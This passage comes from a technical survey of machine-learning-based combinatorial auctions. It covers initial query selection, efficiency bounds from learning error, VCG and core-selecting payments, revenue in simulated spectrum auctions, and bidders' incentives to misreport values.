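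Exploration should also help with payments, because information about an uncertain bundle is useful in every marginal economy, while a greedy question is mainly useful in one. In MRVM, BOCA's revenue was 42.0% of the best possible welfare, 7.58 percentage points higher than in the earlier auction with monotone networks. Without the bound, revenue was still 40.2%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the new starting weights and tuning. With 20 initial questions, the versions with and without the bound were about equal. The bound also increased the computing time for one MRVM auction from 5 hours to 28.

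### Choosing the first questions

The auctioneer has no predictions before the first answers arrive, so MLCA and BOCA start by asking about random bundles. In BOCA's tests, starting with 20 random bundles rather than 40 made no significant difference. It does add five rounds, because the auctioneer asks the remaining questions four at a time.

An alternative is to spread the first bundles out deliberately. Estermann, Kramer and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Active Learning*, borrowed this idea from active learning, in which an algorithm selects its own training examples. Their method, GALI, starts with one random bundle and then repeatedly adds the bundle that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. The distance between bundles $x$ and $s$ is the number of items that only one of them contains:

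$$d(x,s)=\sum_j \big(x_j+s_j-2x_js_j\big).$$

This is linear in $x$ once $s$ is fixed, so a solver can search all $2^m$ bundles without listing them. For each chosen bundle $s$, the solver maximises $d(x,s)$ subject to $d(x,s)\le d(x,s')$ for every other chosen bundle $s'$. The auctioneer then adds the solution with the greatest distance. The second bundle is always the complement of the first, so an auctioneer who began with A in the example would ask about BC next. GALI doesn't use the bidders' answers, so bidders can receive all the initial questions at once. But because it doesn't account for what they want, its bundles are probably no easier to value than random ones.

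A variant called GALO, which Estermann (2025), in *The Role of Representation Learning in Advancing Deep Learning*, tested alongside it, does use the answers. It trains a network on the first few and then asks about the bundle whose predicted value is farthest from any value the bidder has reported. The tests covered 51 auctions each in GSVM and LSVM and 21 in MRVM:

| Domain | Random start | GALI | GALO |
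|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 97.95% (0.32) | 99.18% (0.20) | 99.53% (0.13) |
| LSVM | 96.80% (0.41) | 97.55% (0.32) | 97.45% (0.30) |
| MRVM | 96.20% (0.18) | 96.42% (0.20) | 96.17% (0.13) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The 2023 paper labels them standard deviations, but standard deviations would be far larger for GSVM auctions that ranged from 92% to 100%. GALI clearly does better in GSVM, where it found the efficient allocation in 61% of auctions, compared with 27% for random bundles. In LSVM the gain is small enough to be due to chance. In MRVM there is almost no gain, which Estermann attributes to the tiny number of initial questions relative to the number of bundles.

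With 20 initial questions in GSVM, GALI's least efficient auction reached 91.7% efficiency, compared with 84.1% for random bundles. After the initial questions, GALI needed 16% fewer questions than random bundles in GSVM and 18% fewer in LSVM.

All these auctions used the 2018 forerunner of MLCA, which can stop early after a poor start. GALI may therefore help less in MLCA, where the questions continue until the budget runs out.

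The hybrid auction in *Prices, Bids, Values* avoids the problem by starting with demand queries, so bidders name the bundles themselves. After the initial questions, its efficiency was up to 20 percentage points higher than that of an auction that started with value queries. It needed at least 42% fewer questions than BOCA to reach the same efficiency. It did not estimate uncertainty, which its designers leave for future work. These results do not show that exploration is useless, because the hybrid auction and BOCA differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet published a test of BOCA's bound in an auction that starts with demand queries.

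## How close to efficient is the outcome guaranteed to be?

No auction that stops after a few hundred answers can guarantee a useful share of the best possible welfare in every case, because Nisan and Segal's lower bound applies however the auctioneer chooses the questions. Brero and colleagues do prove that the outcome is close to efficient if each bidder's surrogate is accurate on the bundles that bidder receives in the learned optimum and in the truly efficient allocation.

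### From prediction errors to lost welfare

Write $V$ for true welfare, $\tilde V$ for predicted welfare, $a^*$ for the efficient allocation and $\tilde a$ for the learned optimum. Suppose each surrogate is off by at most $\delta_1$ on its bidder's bundle in $\tilde a$ and by at most $\delta_2$ on its bidder's bundle in $a^*$. Adding and subtracting the two predictions splits the lost welfare into three parts:

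$$V(a^*)-V(\tilde a)=\big[V(a^*)-\tilde V(a^*)\big]+\big[\tilde V(a^*)-\tilde V(\tilde a)\big]+\big[\tilde V(\tilde a)-V(\tilde a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the surrogates underrate the efficient allocation. It adds up $n$ errors of at most $\delta_2$ each, so it is at most $n\delta_2$. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\tilde a$ has the highest predicted welfare of all feasible allocations, including $a^*$. The last bracket is the amount by which the surrogates overrate the learned optimum, which is at most $n\delta_1$. Dividing by $V(a^*)$ gives

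$$1-\frac{V(\tilde a)}{V(a^*)}\le\frac{n(\delta_1+\delta_2)}{V(a^*)}.$$

This holds however the auctioneer obtained the surrogates, even from false reports. In round 1 of the three-item example, the four relevant predictions were:

| Allocation | Bidder | Bundle | Predicted | True | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimum | 1 | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Learned optimum | 2 | BC | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
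| Efficient | 1 | AB | 5.5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Efficient | 2 | C | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

So $\delta_1=0.5$ and $\delta_2=3.5$, and the bound on the loss is $2\times4/13=8/13$, or 62%. Adding up the four actual errors, instead of using the largest one for every bidder, gives 4.5/13, or 35%. The true loss was 2/13, or 15%. The remaining slack comes from the signs of the three brackets, which are 4, −1.5 and −0.5. The 4.5 leaves out the −1.5 and counts the −0.5 as +0.5.

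If the solver runs out of time, the middle bracket can be positive. Suppose it returns an allocation whose predicted welfare is within $g$ of the highest. Then the middle bracket is at most $g$, and the loss is at most

$$\frac{n(\delta_1+\delta_2)+g}{V(a^*)}.$$

Brero and colleagues do not state this version, but it follows directly from their proof. Stopping the solver within 1% of the optimum, as in the tests of monotone networks, adds roughly one percentage point to the bound. With the exponential kernel in LSVM, the solver's optimality gap was still 5.31 after a minute, which pushes the bound above 100% and makes it useless.

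### Why the final allocation does at least as well

The auctioneer chooses the final allocation using the bidders' reports. By the end of each round, every bidder has reported a value for its bundle in that round's learned optimum, so the auctioneer can choose that allocation in the final winner determination problem. If all reports are truthful, the final allocation has the highest true welfare among those the auctioneer can choose. It is therefore at least as good as $\tilde a$, and the bound on $\tilde a$ also applies to it.

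The same is true in every round, so the smallest bound applies. In the example, the bound is 62% in round 1 and 35% in round 3, but zero in round 2, where the surrogates correctly predicted the values of 9 for AB and 4 for C. The outcome must therefore be efficient, even though bidder 1's surrogate in round 2 predicted a value of −2 for C instead of 1.

Brero and colleagues state the result for the surrogates of any economy, but the argument holds in general only for the main economy. For example, the learned optimum of an economy without bidder 3 gives bidder 3 nothing, so its predicted welfare can be lower than that of $a^*$, and the middle bracket can then be positive.

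Similar reasoning shows that an extra truthful value report never lowers efficiency. Let $\mathcal F_R$ be the allocations that the auctioneer can choose given the reports $R$, and let $R'$ contain the same reports and some more. Every allocation in $\mathcal F_R$ is also in $\mathcal F_{R'}$, so

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal F_{R'}}V(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in\mathcal F_R}V(a).$$

*Prices, Bids, Values* proves this and shows that enough value queries always lead to full efficiency, at the latest when every bidder has valued every bundle. Demand queries don't guarantee full efficiency, and their answers can even reduce efficiency. An auction that allocates according to its surrogates can also become less efficient as it gathers data. In round 3 of the example, more data lowered the learned optimum's welfare from 13 to 11.

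This result requires truthful reports. If bidder 2 claimed that all three items together were worth 20 instead of its true value of 10, it would win everything, and efficiency would fall from 100% to 77%. The result also compares an auction only with a shorter version of itself, so a longer auction that asks different questions from the start can still do worse.

### What the auctioneer can calculate

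During the sale, the auctioneer can calculate part of the bound. Once the bidders have answered a round's questions, it knows the surrogates' errors on the learned optimum, and therefore $\delta_1$. The bound also stays valid if it replaces $V(a^*)$ with the best reported welfare so far, which is never higher. But it cannot calculate $\delta_2$, because it does not know which allocation is efficient, and a bundle it has never asked about could be worth far more than predicted. For this reason, Brero and colleagues write that their mechanism "cannot provide useful efficiency guarantees".

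An average learning error estimated from earlier auctions would be a poor substitute for the errors in the bound. In LSVM, the quadratic kernel's average error after 200 reports was 15.1, and welfare in the simulated auctions was about 533. If the errors on the relevant bundles had been average, the bound for six bidders would have been $12\times15.1/533$, or 34%, while the learned optimum actually lost 7.4%. In MRVM, the same calculation gives about 12%, taking the published welfare figures to be in millions, but the actual loss was 18%. Because the solver found the exact optimum, the bound must hold, so the errors on the relevant bundles must have been larger than average. This is probably because the learned optimum tends to include bundles that the model overvalues.

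If values are monotone, the auctioneer can instead use the upper limits that the reports imply for other bundles, and look for the allocation with the highest total limit. After round 2 of the example, no allocation has a total limit above 13. For instance, giving AC to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 is worth at most 13, because bidder 1 reported 10 for all three items and bidder 2 reported 3 for B. The auctioneer already has an allocation worth 13, so it can prove that the sale is efficient. With 500 reports and $2^{98}$ bundles, most limits would be far too high for this to work.

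### Surrogates as approximate clearing prices

The surrogates' predictions $\tilde v_i(x)$ can be read as personalised prices, and the learning error also bounds how far these prices are from clearing the market. If the surrogates were perfect, the prices would clear it exactly. Otherwise, the bidders and the seller might prefer something other than the efficient allocation, and the distance from clearing is the total subsidy needed to make them all accept it.

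A bidder needs enough to make up for not getting its favourite bundle at these prices. The seller needs enough to make up for the revenue it would have earned by selling the learned optimum. In the sum, the prices of the bundles in $a^*$ cancel out, because the bidders pay them and the seller receives them. This leaves

$$\sum_i\max_x\big(v_i(x)-\tilde v_i(x)\big)+\tilde V(\tilde a)-V(a^*).$$

If $\Delta$ is the largest error on any bundle for any bidder, the first term is at most $n\Delta$. Since $V(a^*)$ is at least $V(\tilde a)$, the remaining part is at most $\tilde V(\tilde a)-V(\tilde a)$, which is at most $n\delta_1$. The total subsidy is therefore at most $n(\Delta+\delta_1)$. Brero and colleagues prove this for any prices that would clear the market if the surrogates were correct. If the prices would clear that market only with a subsidy of $\delta_3$, the bound rises by $\delta_3$.

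With the surrogates from round 1 as prices, bidder 1 would pay 5.5 for AB and gain 3.5, and bidder 2 would pay 3.5 for C and gain 0.5. Neither could do better with another bundle, so both would accept the efficient allocation without a subsidy. The seller would earn 9 from the efficient allocation and 10.5 from the learned optimum, so it would need a subsidy of 1.5. The limit from the formula is $2\times(3.5+0.5)=8$.

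This result requires small errors on all $2^m$ bundles, whereas the efficiency bound requires them on only two bundles per bidder. Brero and colleagues note that deriving the efficiency bound through prices gives the same bound. The price view is mainly useful for comparing MLCA with the clock auction, which is also designed to find approximate clearing prices but has only one price per product.

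### Exact guarantees for simple value functions

Stronger guarantees are possible if the auctioneer knows that the bidders' values have a simple form. In GSVM, 171 questions about single items and pairs reveal a bidder's entire value function, and the auctioneer can then calculate the efficient allocation. For 98 licences, the same method would take almost 5,000 questions, well above a cap of 500.

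The auctioneer does not always need to learn a bidder's whole value function to find the best allocation. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) studies this difference, mainly for two truthful bidders with monotone values. In one example, each bidder is satisfied with any bundle of at least $k$ items, except for one particular bundle of exactly $k$ items. The value of $k$ and the exception can differ between bidders. With 98 items, finding the exception can take about $2.5\times10^{28}$ value queries, but finding the best allocation takes at most $4+\log_2 98$, or about 11. The auctioneer finds the first bidder's $k$ by repeatedly halving the range, then finds two bundles of that size that satisfy this bidder. It then asks the second bidder about the items left over from one of these bundles. If those items do not satisfy the second bidder, giving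 the first bidder the other bundle and the second bidder the rest is at least as good as any other allocation.

Other simple-looking values are too hard for every strategy based on value queries. Blum and colleagues arrange $n$ items in a square grid. One bidder is satisfied with any full row and the other with any full column. Every row crosses every column, so they cannot both be satisfied. A coin is then flipped for each item. The row bidder is also satisfied with all the items that land heads, and the column bidder with all those that land tails, so one split of the items satisfies both.

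To find the split, the auctioneer has to ask about bundles that contain no full row or column, since it already knows the answers for bundles that do. Each bundle it asks the row bidder about lacks at least one item from each row, and the answer is yes only if all the missing items are tails, which has a probability of at most $2^{-\sqrt n}$. The same argument applies to the column bidder. The expected number of questions is therefore at least $\tfrac12\,2^{\sqrt n}-2$, which is 510 for a grid of 100 items and more than 500,000 for one of 400. An auctioneer who doesn't find the split gets only half the possible welfare. Blum and colleagues proved that the number of questions still grows exponentially with $\sqrt n$ if the auctioneer can also ask demand queries with item prices.

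Large bundles make this hard. If every bundle that a bidder specifically wants has at most about $\log_2 n$ items, the auctioneer can split the items between the two bidders at random, ask both for their values, and repeat. Suppose each bidder's bundle in the best allocation has three items. A random split gives both bidders what they need with probability $2^{-6}$, so 293 splits find the best allocation with 99% probability. With six items each, it takes about 19,000 splits. The method is impractical for ten bidders who each need three particular items, because a random division assigns all 30 items correctly with probability $10^{-30}$.

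*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) uses more powerful questions, with a price for every bundle instead of every item. The auctioneer runs a separate learning algorithm for each bidder. This can be any algorithm that learns a value function exactly by asking for values and checking whether its current guess is right. When all the algorithms are ready to check their guesses, the auctioneer calculates the best allocation according to those guesses, along with prices that support it. It then asks each bidder whether the bundle they were allocated is the one they would most like to buy at those prices. If everyone says yes, the allocation is efficient and the auction ends.

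If a bidder prefers another bundle at these prices, its algorithm's guess must be wrong about the value of at least one of the two, because under that guess the proposed bundle was at least as good. Two value queries show which value is wrong, and the algorithm continues from there. At worst, it learns the bidder's whole value function.

For a bidder who wants any one of $t$ listed bundles, this takes at most $t+1$ price questions and $tm$ value queries, plus up to two value queries after each rejected proposal. In the grid with 400 items, each bidder has 21 such bundles, so the limit is about 8,400 value queries. This limit depends on how the auctioneer represents the values. A sum of item values takes $2^m-1$ entries as a list of bundles but only $m$ terms as a polynomial. For polynomials, however, the limit that Lahaie and Parkes quote is about 46 million value queries for a GSVM function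 with all 171 terms, while querying every bundle would take only 262,144.

Lahaie and Parkes's procedure and MLCA both calculate the best allocation according to learned values, but MLCA never asks bidders whether they would accept it at supporting prices, so it cannot confirm that it has found the efficient allocation. That check requires bidders to understand a personalised price list that can be as complicated as their own value function. Lahaie and Parkes also assumed truthful answers and left incentives for later work.

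### A guarantee for most auctions

The auctioneer can assume a probability distribution over the bidders' values instead of restricting their form. In *Probably Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions via Machine Learning*, Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2017) call an auction probably approximately efficient if its loss stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability covers both the bidders' values and the random choice of initial questions. Their early design treated all reports as truthful and allocated the items according to the predictions.

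They start with a prediction interval, a margin $\eta_i(x)$ that the error on bundle $x$ exceeds only with a small probability. For ten independent bidders and $\delta=10\%$, each bidder's interval may fail about 1% of the time. Their theorem then replaces the fixed errors in the learning-error bound with these margins:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sum_i\eta_i(a^*_i)+\sum_i\eta_i(\tilde a_i)}{V(a^*)}.$$

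The proof has a gap. The intervals hold for any bundle fixed in advance, but the auctioneer picks the learned optimum because its predictions are high. Suppose a single bidder wants one of the 127 non-empty bundles of seven items and has no use for the others. The model predicts every value correctly, except that it greatly overrates one bundle, which varies at random with the training data. Any given bundle is overrated in fewer than 1% of cases, so its 99% margin is zero, and the theorem implies no loss in 99% of auctions. But the overrated bundle always has the highest prediction, so the auctioneer picks it and almost every auction loses all the value. The proof also treats two statements that each hold with probability $1-\delta$ as if they held together with that probability, when the assumptions ensure only $1-2\delta$.

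Margins that hold for all bundles at once would fix the argument, but they would be much wider. The paper's other theorem avoids the problem by assuming complete data. It shows that if the kernel can fit any values exactly, the loss is zero once every bidder has valued all $2^m$ bundles.

The simulations in the 2017 paper estimate the efficiency loss without relying on either theorem. The researchers ran 100 auctions per setting and reported the efficiency that 90% of the auctions reached. With 40 random initial questions per bidder and a few more chosen by the model, this was 92% in GSVM with the quadratic kernel and 77% in LSVM with the exponential kernel. Without a model, it was 43% in both. These figures are reliable only to the extent that real bidders resemble the simulated ones.

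## What do winners pay, and are individual rationality and no-deficit assured?

The efficiency of a learned auction depends on its surrogates, but the auctioneer calculates every payment from the values that bidders reported. MLCA therefore keeps the VCG auction's individual rationality (no bidder pays more than the value it reported for what it wins) and no-deficit (the auctioneer never pays out more than it takes in), however bad its predictions are.

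### The payment rule

After the last round, the auctioneer solves the winner determination problem once for all bidders and once more without each bidder in turn, always using the reports. Bidder $i$ then pays

$$p_i=\max_{a\in\mathcal F_R}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a_j)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a^{\text{MLCA}}_j).$$

This is the VCG formula with $\mathcal F_R$, the allocations made up of reported bundles, in place of all feasible allocations.

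In the three-item example, bidder 1 won AB, which it valued at 9, and bidder 2 won C, which it valued at 4. Both bidders had also reported a value of 10 for all three items. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 could have won all three items, so bidder 1 pays $10-4=6$. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 could have won all three, so bidder 2 pays $10-9=1$. The payments would be the same if both bidders had reported values for all seven bundles.

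The match depends on the two questions about ABC, which came from the marginal economies. Without them, bidder 2's highest report would be 7 and bidder 1's would be 9. Bidder 1 would pay $7-4=3$ and bidder 2 would pay $9-9=0$. The allocation would still be efficient, but the seller would earn 3 instead of 7.

If bidders are truthful and the allocation is efficient, missing reports can only lower the payments, because they reduce the number of allocations considered in the first term's maximum and don't change the second term. An inefficient allocation can raise payments, because it may give the other bidders less value than the efficient one would.

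### Why no bidder pays more than it reported

Let $a^{-i}$ be the best allocation for the others when bidder $i$ is absent. Subtracting the payment from bidder $i$'s reported value gives

$$\hat v_i(a^{\text{MLCA}}_i)-p_i=\sum_{j}\hat v_j(a^{\text{MLCA}}_j)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a^{-i}_j).$$

If bidder $i$ gets the empty bundle and the others keep their bundles from $a^{-i}$, the allocation is feasible because no item is assigned twice. It also belongs to $\mathcal F_R$, because the empty bundle counts as reported at a value of zero. The auctioneer could therefore have chosen it in the main problem, where its total is the last sum in the equation. Since $a^{\text{MLCA}}$ has the highest total in that problem, the difference cannot be negative.

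The proof fails without the convention about the empty bundle. Suppose bidder 1 had reported only a value of 1 for C, and bidder 2 had reported only values of 6 for AB and 10 for ABC. If both had to receive a bundle they had reported, bidder 1 would get C and bidder 2 would get AB. Bidder 1 would then pay $10-6=4$ for an item it valued at 1.

A rule that every bidder must win something would have the same effect. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) explicitly requires that the allocation remain feasible when any one bidder's bundle is replaced with the empty bundle. Brero and colleagues allow other definitions of feasibility, so an auctioneer should check this condition before adding rules about who may win.

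### Why the auctioneer never pays a bidder

When bidder $i$ is absent, the other bidders can still receive the bundles they won, because those bundles don't overlap and each is in its bidder's report set. Their highest total reported value without bidder $i$ is therefore at least their total in the final allocation, so $p_i\ge 0$.

Nonnegative payments from every bidder are more than no-deficit requires, since an auction could break even while paying one bidder with another's money. Together, the two proofs show that a bidder who wins nothing pays zero, because the payment is at least zero and at most the reported value of the empty bundle, which is zero.

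Both arguments also work for other kinds of report. In *iMLCA*, bidders answer with ranges and the auctioneer uses the lower end of each, so no bidder pays more than the lower end it reported for its bundle. If a bidder has chosen a bundle at given prices but never reported a value for it, the hybrid auction in *Prices, Bids, Values* treats the bundle's total price as the bid. For a truthful bidder, that is never more than the bundle is worth.

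### What the guarantees leave out

Neither proof uses the surrogates. The surrogates determine which bundles enter the report sets, but both inequalities hold for any report sets, even if the questions are random or the answers are false.

An auction that determines its outcome from predictions loses this protection. After round 2 of the example, the linear surrogate predicts that bidder 1 values B at 2.75, although bidder 1 has reported 2. If the auctioneer allocated and charged by predictions, bidder 1 could pay up to 2.75 for B. *Combinatorial Auctions via Machine Learning-based Preference Elicitation* gives this as a reason for abandoning the 2017 design, which allocated the items by predicted value.

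Individual rationality guarantees only that winners pay no more than the value they reported. Suppose bidder 2 reported 12 for AC, which is worth 7 to it, and all other reports stayed the same. The auctioneer would sell AC to bidder 2 and B to bidder 1, for a reported total of 14 instead of 13. Bidder 2 would pay $10-2=8$, which is less than the 12 it reported but 1 more than the bundle is worth to it. An operator that overestimates its future profits by honest mistake runs the same risk.

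No-deficit promises even less to the seller, because an auction that gives everything away also satisfies it.

### If the solver stops early

Both proofs assume that the solver finds the best allocation for each set of reports. This is easier than solving the ML-based WDP, with at most 5,000 bids for ten bidders who each answer 500 questions, but a solver could still run out of time.

Individual rationality can fail if the solver stops early on the main problem. Suppose it gives B to bidder 1 and AC to bidder 2, for a total reported value of 9. Bidder 1 would then pay $10-7=3$ for a bundle it valued at 2, and bidder 2 would pay $10-2=8$ for a bundle it valued at 7.

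If the solver stops early on a marginal problem, no-deficit can fail. Suppose it finds the efficient allocation for the main economy, but for the economy without bidder 1 it returns only B for bidder 2, worth 3. Bidder 1's payment would be $3-4=-1$. No solver would make this mistake with a single bidder, but one could make it with nine.

A repair follows from the two proofs, although it is a derivation and not part of the published auction. The auctioneer collects the allocations found in all $n+1$ problems in a pool $P$ and uses the whole pool for every calculation:

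$$\bar a\in\arg\max_{b\in P}\sum_j\hat v_j(b_j),\qquad p_i=\max_{b\in P}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(b_j)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(\bar a_j).$$

Since $\bar a$ is in the pool, the maximum is at least as large as the sum subtracted from it, so no payment is negative. Adding bidder $i$'s reported value to the others' total for the pool allocation that is best for them cannot lower that total, and $\bar a$ has the highest total in the pool when all bidders are counted. Bidder $i$'s reported value minus its payment is therefore at least zero, as individual rationality requires.

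The repair restores the guarantees but does not recover the lost welfare. In the first failure, the pool contains the two allocations that each give everything to one bidder, for a total value of 10. The auctioneer would choose one of them, and the winner would pay 10 for a bundle it valued at 10, with 77% efficiency. *Compact Bid Languages and Core Pricing in Large Multi-item Auctions* develops other ways to calculate payments when the solver cannot guarantee an optimum, and applies them to television advertising.

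### The earlier design: a separate auction for each payment

The 2018 forerunner of MLCA, which Brero, Lubin and Seuken called the pseudo-VCG mechanism (PVM), puts more distance between a bidder and its own payment. Its $n+1$ separate runs, one for the main economy and one for each marginal economy, start from the same initial reports, and each ends with the best allocation for the reports collected in that run. The auctioneer then compares these $n+1$ allocations using all the reports and sells according to the best one, $a^{\text{PVM}}$. Bidder $i$ pays

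$$p_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j\big(a^{(-i)}_j\big)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j\big(a^{\text{PVM}}_j\big),$$

where $a^{(-i)}$ comes from the run without bidder $i$, whose answers therefore cannot affect the first term.

PVM is individually rational, because $a^{\text{PVM}}$ has the highest reported value among a set of allocations that includes $a^{(-i)}$, but it does not guarantee no-deficit. Suppose the run without bidder 3 finds an allocation worth 90 to the others, but the final allocation gives them bundles worth 95. Bidder 3's payment is then $-5$. This cannot happen in MLCA, where all the others' reports count in every marginal problem, so the bundles worth 95 would also be available in the problem without bidder 3. The drawback is that a bidder can indirectly influence which questions its rivals answer, and so its own payment, which matters for truthfulness.

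Brero, Lubin and Seuken saw no deficits in their main experiments. They note that a floor on payments would prevent deficits but slightly weaken the incentive property.

In the three-item example, PVM would have stopped with A for bidder 1 and BC for bidder 2. Bidder 1 would have paid $10-7=3$ and bidder 2 would have paid $10-4=6$. The seller would have earned 9 from this worse allocation, compared with 7 in MLCA, and each bidder would have gained 1 instead of 3.

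Separate runs also need many questions. In the simulated MRVM auctions, PVM asked each bidder 264 questions on average and 626 at most. A variant that divided bidders into four groups and excluded one group at a time reduced the average to 141 and lowered efficiency only from 94.6% to 94.0%.

Avoiding a deficit requires careful grouping. The variant put each of the three national bidders in a different group. When the three groups were instead arranged so that at least one run excluded two national bidders, the auction often ran a deficit. Without two of the largest bidders, the others could achieve so little value that the first term of the payment formula became too small.

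### Core-selecting payments

VCG payments can be very low when items are complements. Suppose a national operator bids 100 million for the British Columbia and Alberta licences together and nothing for either alone. One regional operator bids 100 million for British Columbia, and another bids 100 million for Alberta. The regional operators win. If either were absent, the remaining bidders could achieve a total value of 100 million, which the other regional operator already gets, so both winners pay zero even though the national operator bid 100 million for the two licences. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) calls this kind of example a classic.

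Auctioneers dislike such results because the seller loses money and the losers have an obvious complaint. Core-selecting payments prevent both by making sure that no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. For any group $C$, let $w(C)$ be the highest reported total that its members could achieve if they had all the items to themselves, and let $W$ be the set of winners. The payments must satisfy

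$$\sum_{i\in W\setminus C}p_i\ \ge\ w(C)-\sum_{j\in C}\hat v_j(a_j),\qquad p_i\le\hat v_i(a_i).$$

*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) describes these as group VCG prices, because winners outside $C$ must together pay at least the loss they cause the members of $C$. If $C$ is everyone except bidder $i$, then bidder $i$ must pay at least its VCG payment. If $C$ contains only the national operator, the regional operators must together pay at least 100 million.

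Many payments can satisfy these conditions. The most common rule, VCG-nearest, picks the payments closest to the VCG payments among those with the lowest total. Under this rule, each regional operator would pay 50 million. According to *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022), more than ten spectrum auctions have used this rule and raised over 20 billion dollars. Canada's surcharge on Vickrey prices in 2014 served the same purpose. The American incentive auction that ended in 2017 used VCG payments, and Prasad and colleagues report that some winners paid nothing for packages on which losers had bid competitively.

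MLCA can use a core-selecting payment rule without any other change, because such rules also need only the final reports. Individual rationality and no-deficit still hold, because the core conditions cap each payment at the reported value, and core payments are never below VCG payments, which are never negative. Payments that meet these conditions always exist. For example, every winner can pay its full reported value, since no group can achieve more than the highest reported total.

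The main drawback is that bidders can gain by lying about their values. If the first regional operator had bid 50 million instead of 100 million, it would still have won and its payment would have fallen to 25 million. Prasad and colleagues show that when VCG payments are outside the core, as is typical with complements, no core-selecting auction can make truth-telling a dominant strategy unless the auctioneer knows something about the bidders' values in advance. Keeping the total payment as low as possible minimises the sum of what the bidders could gain by lying.

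A core-selecting rule also cannot make up for questions that the auctioneer never asked. In the three-item example without the marginal questions, payments of 3 and 0 satisfy every core constraint computed from the reports. But bidder 2 would have paid up to 10 for all three items and had not been asked to report this. With that report, bidder 1 would have had to pay at least 6.

### Revenue in simulated sales

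Brero and colleagues measured revenue as a share of welfare, with truthful bidders and the quadratic kernel. They compared MLCA with a simulated clock auction in which bidders reported values for every bundle they had requested, and for the other bundles that were most profitable at the final clock prices. Each bidder reported up to 100 of these other bundles in GSVM and 500 in LSVM and MRVM, the same as MLCA's question caps. The last column shows VCG payments with full information about every bidder's values.

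| Domain | MLCA, VCG rule | MLCA, VCG-nearest | CCA, VCG rule | CCA, VCG-nearest | Full-information VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 68.4% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| LSVM | 80.9% | 84.5% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 83.1% |
| MRVM | 40.5% | 40.7% | 30.0% | 34.5% | 42.2% |

The two auctions raise similar revenue in the small domains. In MRVM, the clock auction raises about ten percentage points less under the VCG rule, and switching to the core-selecting rule closes less than half of that gap. Brero and colleagues think this is most likely because MLCA asks about the marginal economies and the clock auction does not. The example fits this explanation, but their revenue tables don't include an MLCA run without marginal questions, which would have tested it directly.

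An auction can earn more revenue while being less efficient. In MRVM, MLCA with linear surrogates earned 42.7% revenue, more than VCG with full information, but its efficiency was 93.9%, compared with 96.4% for the quadratic kernel. As in the PVM example, an inefficient allocation can make the winners pay more.

*Prices, Bids, Values* reports the revenue of its hybrid auction, which asks each bidder 40 demand queries and then 60 value queries, and compares it with BOCA, which asks 100 value queries. Both use VCG payments:

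| Domain | Hybrid auction | BOCA |
|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 70.2% | not tested |
| LSVM | 79.4% | 73.5% |
| SRVM | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| MRVM | 28.0% | 42.0% |

In MRVM, the hybrid auction is more efficient than BOCA but raises a third less revenue. The hybrid's designers attribute the lower revenue to its demand queries. Suppose an operator asks for the Alberta licence at a price of 70 million when the licence is worth 130 million to it. The auctioneer counts this as a bid of 70 million. If a rival wins Alberta and faces no other bid, the rival pays 70 million instead of the 130 million it would have paid had the operator bid its full value.

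Competition in MRVM is weak, so prices stay low during the demand queries and the resulting bids are far below the true values. In a version of the auction without the step that asks bidders to value their provisional winnings, the first value query raised the total value of the winning bids by more than 70%. Only the 60 value queries raise payments much in MRVM, and BOCA uses 100 value queries.

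## Do bidders have reason to tell the truth?

The efficiency results for learned auctions assume that bidders answer truthfully. In a VCG auction with complete reports, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. MLCA computes VCG payments from partial reports, and each answer also trains the learned value model that helps choose the next questions. A bidder may therefore gain from a false answer that changes what the auctioneer asks next.

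Subtracting the payment from bidder $i$'s true value for its bundle splits its utility into two parts:

$$u_i=\underbrace{v_i(a^{\text{MLCA}}_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(a^{\text{MLCA}}_j)}_{W}\;-\;\underbrace{\max_{a\in\mathcal F_R}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a_j)}_{W_{-i}}.$$

$W$ is the welfare of the main economy, counting bidder $i$'s true value and the others' reported values. $W_{-i}$ is the highest welfare the others could achieve without bidder $i$, according to their reports. With complete reports, bidder $i$ cannot change $W_{-i}$, and reporting truthfully makes $W$ as large as possible. In MLCA, both depend on $\mathcal F_R$, and therefore on which questions the auctioneer asked. Bidder $i$ can gain by leading the auction to a better allocation, which raises $W$, or by keeping rivals from reporting on the items it wants, which lowers $W_{-i}$.

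### A lie that pays

Suppose an auctioneer sells items A and B to two bidders, with linear regression as the surrogate:

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Bidder 2 has already reported all three values truthfully. The auctioneer has asked bidder 1 only about B and can ask bidder 1 one more question. The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a welfare of 3.

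If bidder 1 truthfully reports 1.1 for B, its surrogate gives B a weight of 1.1 and A a weight of zero. The learned optimum gives B to bidder 1, but bidder 1 has already reported a value for B, so the auctioneer has to ask about another bundle. Predicted welfare is 1.1 if bidder 1 gets both items and 1 if it gets only A, so the auctioneer asks about AB, and bidder 1 answers 2. In the final allocation bidder 1 wins B and pays $2-1=1$, for a utility of 0.1.

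If bidder 1 reports 0.9 instead, the prediction for AB falls to 0.9, and A, with a predicted welfare of 1, becomes the best new question. Bidder 1 truthfully answers 2, wins A and again pays 1, for a utility of 1. The lie left $W_{-1}$ at 2 and raised $W$ from 2.1 to 3, so it also made the auction efficient.

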